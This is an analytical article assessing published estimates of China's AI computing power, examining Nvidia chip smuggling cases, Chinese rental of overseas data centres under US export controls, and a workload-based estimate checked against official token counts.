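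Epoch AI's figure is probably the better central estimate, because it uses more of the case evidence and assumes a more realistic mix of chips. Using it would raise China's total from 2.84 to about 3.05 million H100e, and smuggled chips would then provide about a third of the computing power in China. The similarity of the published estimates is only weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk adopted the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI reused part of the CNAS model.

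### What the cases of autumn 2026 add

In October 2026 a contractor in the Supermicro case pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate US export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea strengthens the evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not show how many chips reached China.

Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS paper, gives better evidence on quantity in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). Grunewald notes that a Bangkok company reportedly received at least about $2.5 billion of the servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total, so it is unlikely that most of the servers stayed there. If all the Supermicro chips went to China, the simplified calculation above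 would give about 725,000 H100e instead of 610,000.

Megaspeed affects the estimate even more. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them when it checked Megaspeed's sites in late 2025, and the remaining 50,000 are the ones in Epoch AI's list. The simplified calculation gives about 430,000 H100e if none of those 50,000 went to China and 790,000 if all of them did.

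Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it has not said how many it found there. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg's investigation, reports that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia told US officials it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia's count to US officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through partners was 50,000 too low. This may be the same gap that appeared in the site checks, so adding the two could count the same chips twice.

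Megaspeed denies smuggling. In a December 2025 statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said that inspections by US and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia has called the claims "debunked". But on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce and Justice departments confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026).

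Other reporting produced a much larger figure than the missing 50,000 chips.

Grunewald cites a report in The Information in which two people who know Alice Huang say she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments that moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That would be 240,000 H100e if all the chips were H100s, or about 420,000 if half were B200s, as in the Supermicro case. Even the smaller number is more than half of ChinaTalk's estimate for all smuggling. If the claim is true and most of the shipments arrived by the end of 2025, the smuggled total is probably at or above Epoch AI's median. But the claim rests on two anonymous sources, and some of the chips may also be in the Megaspeed count.

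In another, much smaller new case, US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian technology company who allegedly helped smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. At the roughly $15,000 to $23,000 per H100e implied by Epoch AI's cases, those servers would contain 13,000 to 20,000 H100e. The 660,000 figure already allows for undetected smuggling, so this case would raise the total only if such discoveries turned out to be more frequent or larger than Epoch AI had assumed.

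Customs data provide a check that does not depend on criminal cases. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written for Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the same prices, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 140,000 to 210,000 H100e. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, such as different rules for recording goods in transit. But the comparison covers only one country and misses anything importers did not declare to Chinese customs as servers. A gap this large from Malaysia alone makes a total of several hundred thousand H100e plausible.

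Megaspeed also kept importing chips after June 2025, when Nvidia says it stopped supplying the company. According to Stanciuc, Malaysian trade records show at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips arriving in November 2025. At roughly 2.3 to 2.5 H100e each, they add up to 40,000 to 44,000 H100e. Megaspeed rents out computing power, and Alibaba is among its customers, so the chips' arrival in Malaysia is not evidence of smuggling into China. Chips that stayed in Malaysia can count towards remote access instead, so their location hardly changes the total computing power that Chinese companies can use.

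## How much computing power do Chinese companies rent abroad?

Chinese companies could use about 1,026,000 H100e in data centres outside China, according to ChinaTalk's supply-side estimate. This is the largest part of the count and has the weakest evidence. None of the four major American cloud providers would tell Zakaria how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. Journalists have uncovered some contracts, but those with published chip numbers total only a fraction of the estimate.

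### Why Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy

US export controls traditionally apply when goods, software or technology move to another country or a new holder. When a developer in Shanghai logs in to a server in Malaysia, the chips stay where they are. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, concluded in January 2009 that the export regulations do not cover selling computing power through the cloud. It confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. A Malaysian data centre could therefore import Nvidia's best chips and rent them to a Chinese company that could not buy them itself.

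Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) suggests that they probably preferred other countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily on US soil.

ChinaTalk made its estimate while these rules still applied. On 19 November 2026 a new rule took effect, which BIS (2026) described as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or owned by a Chinese parent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip speed in the US regulations. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025)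 equates 790 million of these units with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is

$$\frac{12}{790} \times 50{,}000 \approx 760 \text{ H100s}$$

That is about 300 B200s, far fewer than in any of the contracts below. The legality of some older arrangements is also disputed, because BIS used the new rule to make claims about past deployments, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

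### How ChinaTalk reached a million

Zakaria started with overseas clusters that Chinese companies were known to be using or building. The most important is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and involves the American cloud company Oracle and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Zakaria also included projects across Southeast Asia by Tencent and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, and a small cluster that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech uses. The simulation then added allowances for Chinese use of American, European and other Asian data centres, and a multiplier for use that nobody has discovered. In outline:

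$$\text{remote access} = (\text{known clusters} + \text{regional allowances}) \times \text{multiplier}$$

Each input is a range, as in the smuggling simulation, and the 90% interval for the result is 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e.

The best-documented input is INF Tech's cluster, for which Zakaria had a confirmed chip count. The regional allowances are based on tender documents and other reports, which can show individual purchases but not how much Chinese customers rent in total. The multiplier is a guess. If it applies to the whole sum, as ChinaTalk's description suggests, raising it by a tenth would add about 100,000 H100e. Zakaria had heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing for access to "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, but did not know how many neoclouds had agreed.

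Zakaria does not say whether the ranges include only chips that were already running. This matters most for ByteDance and Oracle. SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer, and their biggest joint cluster in Southeast Asia may eventually reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents. One B300-equivalent, the computing power of one of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, is worth roughly 2.3 to 2.5 H100e, so the finished cluster would provide about 575,000 to 625,000 H100e, more than half of ChinaTalk's central estimate. If Zakaria counted the cluster at or near its final size, the estimate could be several hundred thousand H100e too high for the end of 2025.

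ByteDance's project with Aolani, a neocloud founded in Singapore, shows that planned capacity can be much larger than what is already running. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the two companies planned to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, containing 36,000 B200s, according to Awesome Capital's *ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports* (2026). The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani was then operating about $100 million of hardware. Zakaria cites the Journal's report as an example of the advanced chips that Chinese companies can use in Southeast Asia, although the report describes a plan.

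By October, Aolani had committed to about 80 megawatts of data-centre capacity for 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). That is about enough for the ByteDance project. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 2,090 watts per chip for a comparable Blackwell system, so the project's 36,000 chips would need 75 megawatts. Aolani has also signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts, starting in the second half of 2027. That could power roughly 240,000 more chips, or 600,000 H100e, but Aolani has not said that all of them would be for Chinese customers.

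ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies were renting 1,026,000 H100e abroad. That much computing power would need about 1,100 megawatts of electricity at the average efficiency Epoch AI calculates for the Nvidia chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1,900 megawatts and 1.74 million H100e in total at that time, so ChinaTalk's estimate implies that Chinese companies were renting nearly 60% as much computing power abroad as OpenAI was using.

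### The contracts on record

The table shows four arrangements with published chip numbers. The conversions assume 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip.

| Customer | Provider or location | Chips | H100e | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | data centre in Indonesia | about 2,300 Blackwells | about 5,800 | in use, November 2025 |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | about 37,500 | agreed, December 2025 |
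| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | about 36,000 B200s | about 90,000 | planned, March 2026 |
| Tencent | Oracle, Southeast Asia | about 100,000, type unknown | 100,000 if H100s, 250,000 if B200s | agreed, October 2026 |

Tan describes the INF Tech arrangement and Tencent's $1.2 billion Japanese contract. Patrizio (2026) reports in *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent* that Tencent's deal with Oracle is worth $7 billion over five years. Downing (2026) notes in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* that neither company has said which chips the deal covers.

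The price leaves it unclear which chips Tencent is renting from Oracle. It works out at about $1.60 per chip per hour, which Downing puts at 43% below the standard rate for an H100, so the chips could be older. But Tencent is paying Oracle $70,000 per chip over the whole contract, not much less than the $80,000 it is paying for B200s in Japan. The Japanese contract may be shorter, which would make its hourly price higher.

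Only the first two arrangements were in place by the end of 2025, and together they come to about 43,000 H100e, or 4% of ChinaTalk's estimate. Megaspeed, the company under investigation for smuggling, also rents chips to Chinese companies and could add much more. Nvidia found roughly 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. If all of them served Chinese customers, they would add about 86,000 H100e assuming they were H100s, or about 190,000 H100e assuming the mix of chips that Epoch AI used for the missing ones.

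Even with the higher Megaspeed figure, these cases account for less than a quarter of the 1,026,000 H100e. The rest has to come from the Johor cluster, Alibaba's and Tencent's other projects, and unreported rentals.

### King's upper and lower bounds

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, published six weeks after ChinaTalk's articles, gives bounds of 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. The lower bound is based on press reports of what Chinese companies rent. For the upper bound, King started with Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted chips that Chinese customers could not be renting:

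$$20 - 4 - 5 - 2 = 9 \text{ million H100e}$$

The first 4 million are chips that went to China or to companies that do not sell cloud services. American AI labs use the next 5 million at cloud providers. The last 2 million apparently come from Epoch AI's "Other" category, which covers Nvidia's smaller customers, some of which have no computing power to rent out.

King may have subtracted too much for the American labs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their computing power, had about 3 million H100e between them at the end of 2025. King also included data centres that opened as late as May 2026, reasoning that operators need three to six months to test new chips. Subtracting only 3 million would raise the upper bound to 11 million.

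The difference matters little in practice, because both figures are far above what Chinese companies could plausibly be renting, given that the cloud providers' other customers all use the same chips. Chinese companies would have to rent about 11% of the 9 million to reach ChinaTalk's estimate and about 7% to reach King's lower bound. Nobody outside the cloud companies could easily tell whether the share was 7% or 11%.

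King thinks the true figure is probably around 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. This is surprising because 670,000 is a lower bound, and the true figure would be close to it only if journalists had found nearly all the rentals. A modest upward adjustment for undiscovered use could explain why ChinaTalk's estimate is about 50% higher. But King's figure may include chips that were not yet running, because King writes of computing power that China "is renting, or will be renting" in Malaysia.

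ChinaTalk's central estimate looks somewhat high for the end of 2025, because too little of it appears in known contracts and the largest cluster was probably still growing. It may be more accurate for late 2026, after the Aolani and Oracle deals. Using King's figure of 670,000 instead would lower China's total from 2.84 million to about 2.5 million H100e.

King also calculates that a million rented H100e would increase China's computing power by at least 80%. That implies a domestic stock of no more than 1.25 million H100e. ChinaTalk counted 1.8 million inside China, which would make the increase 56%.

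### Can Chinese companies train models on rented chips?

Zakaria doubts that the rented chips are much use for large-scale training because of latency, the delay before data sent from one place arrive at another. In training, latency matters mainly between the chips, because thousands of them exchange results after every step and a slow connection can leave them all idle. Light in an optical fibre takes more than 20 milliseconds to travel the roughly 4,500 kilometres from Johor to Beijing, so a company would struggle to split a tightly linked training run between the two places.

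The distance matters much less if all the chips are in Johor, because developers in China then only have to send training data and instructions and copy back the finished model. A delay of a fraction of a second doesn't affect these transfers.

A reader argued in the article's comments that latency should not prevent training abroad, or even most inference, and that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data were probably a bigger obstacle. ChinaTalk replied that latency was still "a real issue" but accepted that the data rules were another big barrier.

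The reader seems to be right about latency. According to Tan, Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ByteDance also planned to use the Aolani chips for AI research and development outside China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the November rule is meant to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips, so the US government evidently thinks such training is possible.

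Zakaria's conclusion holds for the million H100e as a whole, because they are spread over many sites and providers and no company could use them all in one training run. But what a company can train depends on the size of the cluster it rents. Tan considers INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells enough to fine-tune, or adjust, an existing leading model, but far too few to train a new one. ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani would have about 16 times as many chips.

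The data rules probably affect some uses of rented chips much more than others. A company can train a model abroad on public text and code without exporting user data, but it would have to export that data to train on Chinese users' conversations or to answer their requests using chips in Malaysia. Rented chips are therefore most useful for training on public data and serving customers outside China. Chinese companies still need chips at home for their domestic users.

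### Should rented chips count as China's?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all their computing power from cloud companies, and Epoch AI includes it in its estimates for the two labs. By the same standard, an estimate of what ByteDance can use should include the chips it rents from Oracle. Many of these rentals are also long-term. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years.

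But rented chips are less dependable than owned ones. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* points out that Chinese companies may have to share rented chips with other customers and wait for the operator to install new systems. The companies also depend on the US government, which can pressure the operator by withholding future chips.

Under the November rule, data centres that already provide more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. A data centre might take that risk if it needs no more American chips, but probably not if it is still expanding. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the rule has already put projects in Malaysia that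 rely on Chinese demand in doubt.

If every operator stopped serving Chinese companies, ChinaTalk's total would fall from 2.84 to about 1.8 million H100e. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because BIS may grant some licences and the rule appears not to cover data centres inside the United States. Tan notes that sales to US companies operating there are not exports. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that has passed the House of Representatives, would cover those data centres too.

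Comparisons between countries can also count rented chips twice. For example, ByteDance uses Oracle chips in Johor, which could be included in both the American and Chinese totals. The 1.8 million H100e inside China is a better figure than the 2.8 million total for comparing what each country's companies could keep if the United States cut off access abroad.

Neither figure includes all the chips that run Chinese models. At least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model to their own customers, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026). DeepSeek does not have to rent the chips these companies use, so it can reach foreign users with less computing power of its own.

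## How was the second estimate built up from workloads?

For the demand-side estimate in ChinaTalk, Corvino first works out how many H100-equivalents would have to run without a break to handle all of China's inference. Corvino then allows for idle inference chips, adds a pool of chips for training, and scales up the sum to include chips in transit, in reserve or not yet fully online. The whole calculation fits on one line:

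$$\frac{\dfrac{237{,}000}{0.55} + 128{,}000}{0.20} \approx 2.8 \text{ million H100e}$$

Because of the two divisions, raising the guess for continuous inference by 1,000 H100e adds about 9,000 to the final total, while an extra 1,000 in the training pool adds 5,000.

### Inference

Corvino's 237,000 H100e of continuous inference breaks down as follows:

| Workload | H100e running continuously | Share |
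|---|---|---|
| Enterprise use | 50,000 | 21% |
| Surveillance, military and industrial systems | 45,000 | 19% |
| Recommendation systems | 30,000 | 13% |
| Casual users | about 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Everything else | about 111,000 | 47% |

"Everything else" includes regular chatbot users, video generation, and people abroad whose requests go to Chinese servers.

The enterprise figure starts from American data. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and companies often report usage by the number of tokens. According to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), nearly 200 organisations had passed 1 trillion tokens and more than 9,000 had passed 10 billion. Corvino assumed that each organisation used only the minimum for its group, which gives about 290 trillion tokens, and that one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour. A year has 8,760 hours,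 so

$$\frac{290 \text{ trillion}}{0.8 \text{ million} \times 8{,}760} \approx 41{,}000 \text{ H100e}$$

Corvino treats the 290 trillion tokens as one year's use. OpenAI wrote only that the organisations "have now processed" these amounts, so some of the tokens may be older, which would make the figure too high. But using the minimums undercounts the tokens, because every organisation had passed its group's minimum.

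Corvino then added Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and companies' internal systems, relying largely on an impression of how well each company's enterprise business was doing. Corvino put China's enterprise use at 40% of the American total because Chinese companies have built AI less deeply into their software. If 50,000 H100e is 40%, the American total is 125,000, and only a third of that is based on OpenAI's data.

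Later Chinese figures make the 40% look reasonable. At the end of 2025, about 100 companies were each using more than 1 trillion tokens a year on Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, according to *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报. Volcano Engine handled 49.5% of the tokens on China's public clouds in 2025. If its competitors together had as many customers of that size, China had about as many as OpenAI alone, and OpenAI accounts for a third of Corvino's American total. Corvino considers anything from 20,000 to 70,000 H100e possible for Chinese enterprise use, which would put the final total between 2.5 and 3 million.

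To estimate the compute used by casual users, Corvino started with an official survey that found 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025. The survey counted anyone who had used an AI feature even once, so Corvino assumed 175 to 240 million regular users and perhaps 300 million casual ones. At 1,000 tokens a day each, the casual users generate 300 billion tokens a day, which Corvino converted into about 1,000 H100-equivalents.

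That conversion does not match the one for enterprise use. It requires each H100e to process 12.5 million tokens an hour, about 16 times the enterprise rate. At the enterprise rate of 0.8 million tokens an hour, the casual users would need 15,600 H100e. Corvino also writes that one customer using a trillion tokens a year needs more computing power than tens of millions of casual users. Such a customer uses only as many tokens as 2.7 million casual users, so the comparison depends on the difference between the two rates. Casual users may get smaller models, but those models would have to use about one-sixteenth as much computing power per token to explain the whole difference.

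Recommendation systems choose which videos and products people see on apps such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. They run day and night, and Corvino estimated that they use 30,000 H100e of compute. Much of this work runs on specialised chips unlike the H100, so part of the 30,000 may not belong in a comparison with Zakaria's count.

Corvino is least confident about the 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial systems. China has 600 to 700 million surveillance cameras. Some can detect people with their own small chips, but recognising the same person on several cameras may need a data centre. Even if cameras used all 45,000 H100e, each H100e would have to serve about 14,000 cameras. Military use leaves almost no public evidence. The 45,000 H100e guess accounts for about 410,000 H100e of the final 2.8 million.

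Inference chips are idle some of the time because demand falls at night, operators keep spare capacity for sudden peaks, and chips often wait for data from memory. Corvino assumes an inference utilisation of 55%, the middle of a plausible range of 40% to 70%, so 237,000 H100e of continuous work requires 431,000 H100e of installed chips. The requirement ranges from 339,000 H100e at 70% utilisation to 593,000 at 40%.

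DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers for inference over 24 hours in February 2025, and a maximum of 278, according to its own published data, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. The average was therefore 82% of the peak. At night DeepSeek moved some servers to research and training, which shows that low demand at night need not leave chips unused. The 82% does not directly measure utilisation, because a server assigned to inference can still be idle at times.

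### Training

Training comes in bursts, so Corvino estimated how many chip-hours China spends on it in a year. Corvino started from DeepSeek's disclosure that it trained its V3 model in 2.788 million H800-hours, equivalent to 2,000 chips running for 58 days. An H800 counts as one H100e.

Corvino raised this figure by half, to about 4.2 million, assuming that DeepSeek had under-reported it. Chinese developers have reasons to do so, since a low number makes them look efficient and, to US officials, less in need of chips. But these motives don't show whether they under-report, or by how much. If the whole training budget scales with this figure, dropping the adjustment would lower the final total by about 210,000 H100e.

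Corvino then scaled up from one model to the whole country, assuming that ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent each do several large training runs a year, along with experiments and failed runs. Corvino added smaller amounts for ten mid-sized laboratories and five state or military developers, further allowances for video models, image models and self-driving car simulation, and 50 million H100e-hours for general research. The total is about 298 million H100e-hours a year, equivalent to 71 runs of the enlarged V3 size.

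To convert hours into chips, Corvino assumed that training clusters run for four months a year and are 80% utilised during that time. Each chip then provides 2,336 hours:

$$\frac{298 \text{ million}}{2{,}920 \times 0.8} \approx 128{,}000 \text{ H100e}$$

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the clusters ran for four months. The same work spread evenly over the year would keep only 34,000 H100e busy. If the clusters ran for eight months, the training pool would shrink to 64,000 H100e and the final total would fall by about 320,000.

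Corvino writes that training clusters sit idle or switch to inference between runs. If they switch, China needs fewer separate inference chips, but the calculation adds the training and inference totals as if no chips did both. DeepSeek's use of inference servers for training at night is another reason to expect some overlap.

Corvino also points out that Chinese developers need their best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells, for training, so spare capacity on weaker chips may not help them train new models.

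### From working chips to the whole stock

The unrounded figures for inference (about 431,000 H100e) and training (about 128,000) add up to about 558,000. Corvino calls this the floor, meaning the fewest chips that could do all the estimated work. Dividing it by a whole-fleet utilisation of 20% gives 2.8 million H100e, although the 558,000 already includes some idle chips. A utilisation of 10% gives 5.6 million, and 30% gives 1.9 million.

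Corvino's published range comes from varying only this last percentage. Using the extremes for inference utilisation as well would widen the range to between 1.6 and 7.2 million H100e. Corvino writes that one percentage point of whole-fleet utilisation moves the result by about 186,000 H100e, which is the average between 10% and 30%. Near 20%, one point moves it by about 140,000.

The table shows where the main inputs come from. "Measured" means a company counted and published the number, "borrowed" means Corvino took it from other people's estimates, and "guessed" means it is mainly Corvino's own judgement.

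| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's large customers | nearly 200 above 1 trillion tokens | measured |
| Tokens per H100e-hour | 0.8 million | apparently guessed |
| Chinese enterprise use relative to American | 40% | guessed |
| Surveillance, military and industrial use | 45,000 H100e | guessed |
| Recommendation systems | 30,000 H100e | guessed |
| Casual use | 300 million people, 1,000 tokens a day | guessed, within an official user count |
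| Inference utilisation | 55% | borrowed |
| DeepSeek V3's training run | 2.788 million H800-hours | measured |
| Allowance for under-reporting | 1.5 times | guessed |
| All Chinese training | 298 million H100e-hours a year | guessed, scaled up from V3 |
| Training time per chip | four months at 80% | guessed |
| Whole-fleet utilisation | 20% | borrowed |

Corvino multiplied the two measured inputs by much less certain numbers. The final step, which increases the result fivefold, divides by a percentage that came from conversations and a commonly proposed range.

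### The check against China's token count

China's government publishes a count of the tokens that AI models process, which provides an outside check on the inference figure. A reader asked in ChinaTalk's comments how the estimate could fit the official count of 140 trillion tokens a day, which by the reader's calculation implied 7.3 million H100e. The arithmetic is right at Corvino's enterprise rate:

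$$\frac{140 \text{ trillion}}{0.8 \text{ million} \times 24} \approx 7.3 \text{ million H100e}$$

The 7.3 million H100e would have to run continuously, so the comparable figure is 237,000 rather than 2.8 million, which widens the gap to about 31-fold. Scaling up the 7.3 million for idle chips, as Corvino does, would give China 66 million H100e, more than three times what the leading chip designers have sold worldwide.

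Either the official count is far too high or a chip can process many more tokens than Corvino assumed. DeepSeek's data point to the second explanation. In the same 24 hours, its models read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion. Each of the 226.75 servers held eight H800s, about 1,814 chips in all, so

$$\frac{776 \text{ billion}}{1{,}814 \times 24} \approx 17.8 \text{ million tokens per chip-hour}$$

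This is 22 times Corvino's enterprise rate. At DeepSeek's rate, 140 trillion tokens a day would need about 330,000 H100e.

The rate can vary so much because some tokens take far less chip time than others. A model reads many tokens of a request at once but writes its answer one token at a time. A chip can offset this slower step by writing answers to many users at once. If a request repeats earlier text, the system can also reuse stored results and skip most of the work. DeepSeek did this for 342 billion of its 608 billion input tokens. Leaving those out lowers the rate to about 10 million tokens per chip-hour. Counting only the tokens that the models wrote gives 3.9 million, still nearly five times Corvino's rate.

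An independent test of DeepSeek's model on 96 H100s gave similar results. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports speeds of 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second for each eight-chip server, with separate servers for reading input and writing output. At DeepSeek's ratio of input to output, and without reusing any stored results, that is about 18 million tokens per chip-hour. The test ran at full load, so ordinary service would probably be slower.

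The official count of daily tokens has meanwhile risen well above 140 trillion. It was more than 30 trillion in June 2025, according to TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025). CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) gives 100 trillion for the end of 2025 and 140 trillion for March 2026. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports more than 500 trillion by June. A Chinese financial news item, 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026), still gave this as the latest count in mid-November.

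| Date | Tokens a day | H100e at 0.8 million per hour | H100e at 17.8 million per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 30 trillion | 1.6 million | 70,000 |
| December 2025 | 100 trillion | 5.2 million | 234,000 |
| March 2026 | 140 trillion | 7.3 million | 327,000 |
| June 2026 | 500 trillion | 26 million | 1.2 million |

At Corvino's rate of 0.8 million, the June 2026 count would require more chips than the leading designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. That rate cannot be right for China as a whole unless the official numbers are wildly inflated.

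Corvino's inference total is off by much less than the rate is. About 75,000 of the 237,000 H100e are for recommendation, surveillance and similar systems, which the token count probably leaves out. The other 162,000 are less than a third below the 234,000 that DeepSeek's rate gives for the end of 2025.

The total is reasonable because Corvino also assumed far too few tokens. At 0.8 million tokens an hour, 50,000 H100e would process 350 trillion tokens a year, but China's public clouds processed 1,944 trillion in 2025, according to 证券时报. At DeepSeek's rate, those tokens would need only about 12,500 H100e, so 50,000 may be too much for enterprise use. The public clouds handled 9% of that year's official total of 21.1 quadrillion tokens. This suggests that most of China's inference comes from technology companies' own products rather than from outside business customers.

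DeepSeek's rate comes from one company on one day, and other services may well produce fewer tokens per chip. DeepSeek's models generated only 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user. Chinese platforms averaged 78 in August 2026, twice the 2025 average, according to 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026), a summary of a study by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. A chip can usually serve fewer people at once when it answers each of them faster. Many Chinese chips also perform worse than their H100e rating suggests, and generating video may take a different amount of computing power per token.

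Software can improve the rate just as much. After DeepSeek released its V4 model, AMD's engineers made it run more than 100 times faster on AMD chips within 26 days, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance*. This is an extreme case because the software barely worked at first, but it shows that hardware alone does little to determine the number of tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* notes that token totals don't show the size of the models or their growing efficiency. It estimates world demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. China's June count works out at 5.8 billion per second, above that range, so the two figures probably measure different things or describe different dates.

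The official count also has a problem, because its June figure probably includes uses that its March figure missed. ByteDance's Doubao model was already processing more than 120 trillion tokens a day at the start of April, according to Cheng (2026), in *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t daily tokens*. That left only about 20 trillion of the March total for every other model in China. By June, Doubao had reached 180 trillion of the 500 trillion total, which left 320 trillion for the others. Doubao's competitors are unlikely to have grown 16-fold in three months while Doubao grew by half.

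Government institutes disagree about the daily total for June. One under the industry ministry put it at "over 175 trillion", according to IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026), a figure that Doubao alone exceeded. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology supports the figure of 500 trillion and puts it at nearly four times the December level, so its December figure was at least 125 trillion rather than 100 trillion. At DeepSeek's rate, 125 trillion a day would need about 290,000 H100e.

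### The growth scenarios for 2026

Corvino also calculated how many chips China would need by the end of 2026 if inference grew by 2, 5 or 10 times. Corvino kept the training pool at 128,000 H100e, not knowing whether training would become more or less demanding. The results were about 5, 11 and 22 million H100e. Corvino thought 22 million was probably out of reach within the year.

Measured in tokens, demand reached the middle scenario in about six months. The official count rose from 100 trillion a day in December 2025 to 500 trillion in June 2026, a fivefold increase, or nearly fourfold if the academy's December figure is correct. Use also grew quickly on OpenRouter, which gives developers around the world access to many companies' models. Its weekly total was 27 trillion tokens in early April, according to Gasgoo's *Not Hype, the Compute Shortage Is Real* (2026), and 252 trillion in late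 November, according to 东方财富网's *是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%* (2026), a Chinese market report. Chinese models accounted for 166 trillion of the November total, but many of these models run on chips outside China.

Most of this growth comes from heavier use. The number of generative AI users in China rose by only about a sixth, from 602 million at the end of 2025 to just over 700 million by mid-2026. TechNode attributes part of the increase to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps and repeatedly reread their instructions and earlier results.

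China's computing power has grown much more slowly than its official token count. According to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026), the industry ministry's measure of AI computing capacity rose 177%, or 2.8-fold, in the year to June 2026. The token count rose about 17-fold over the same period. Some of the difference may come from changes in what the government counts, but more efficient models and software probably explain much of the rest.

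Supply appears not to have kept up with demand, because prices have risen. In March 2026 Tencent raised the price of input tokens for one of its models by 463%, and Alibaba raised some computing prices by up to 34%, according to Gasgoo. The average price of Chinese AI models has roughly doubled since the second half of 2025, from 6.8 to 13.46 yuan on the academy's standardised measure.

Corvino's scenarios assume that five times as much inference needs five times as many inference chips. This is true only if each chip keeps doing the same amount of work, so the growth in tokens does not mean that China has close to 11 million H100e. To grow from 2.8 million to 11 million in a year, China would have had to add more than 8 million, over nine times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

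## Does the agreement between the two estimates show that they are right?

The two estimates, 2.84 and 2.79 million H100e, are within 2% of each other. In ChinaTalk, Zakaria called this surprising given the uncertainties in both and wrote that it suggests "we may be on the right track". Corvino thought the demand-side estimate was less precise than the count but useful as a cross-check.

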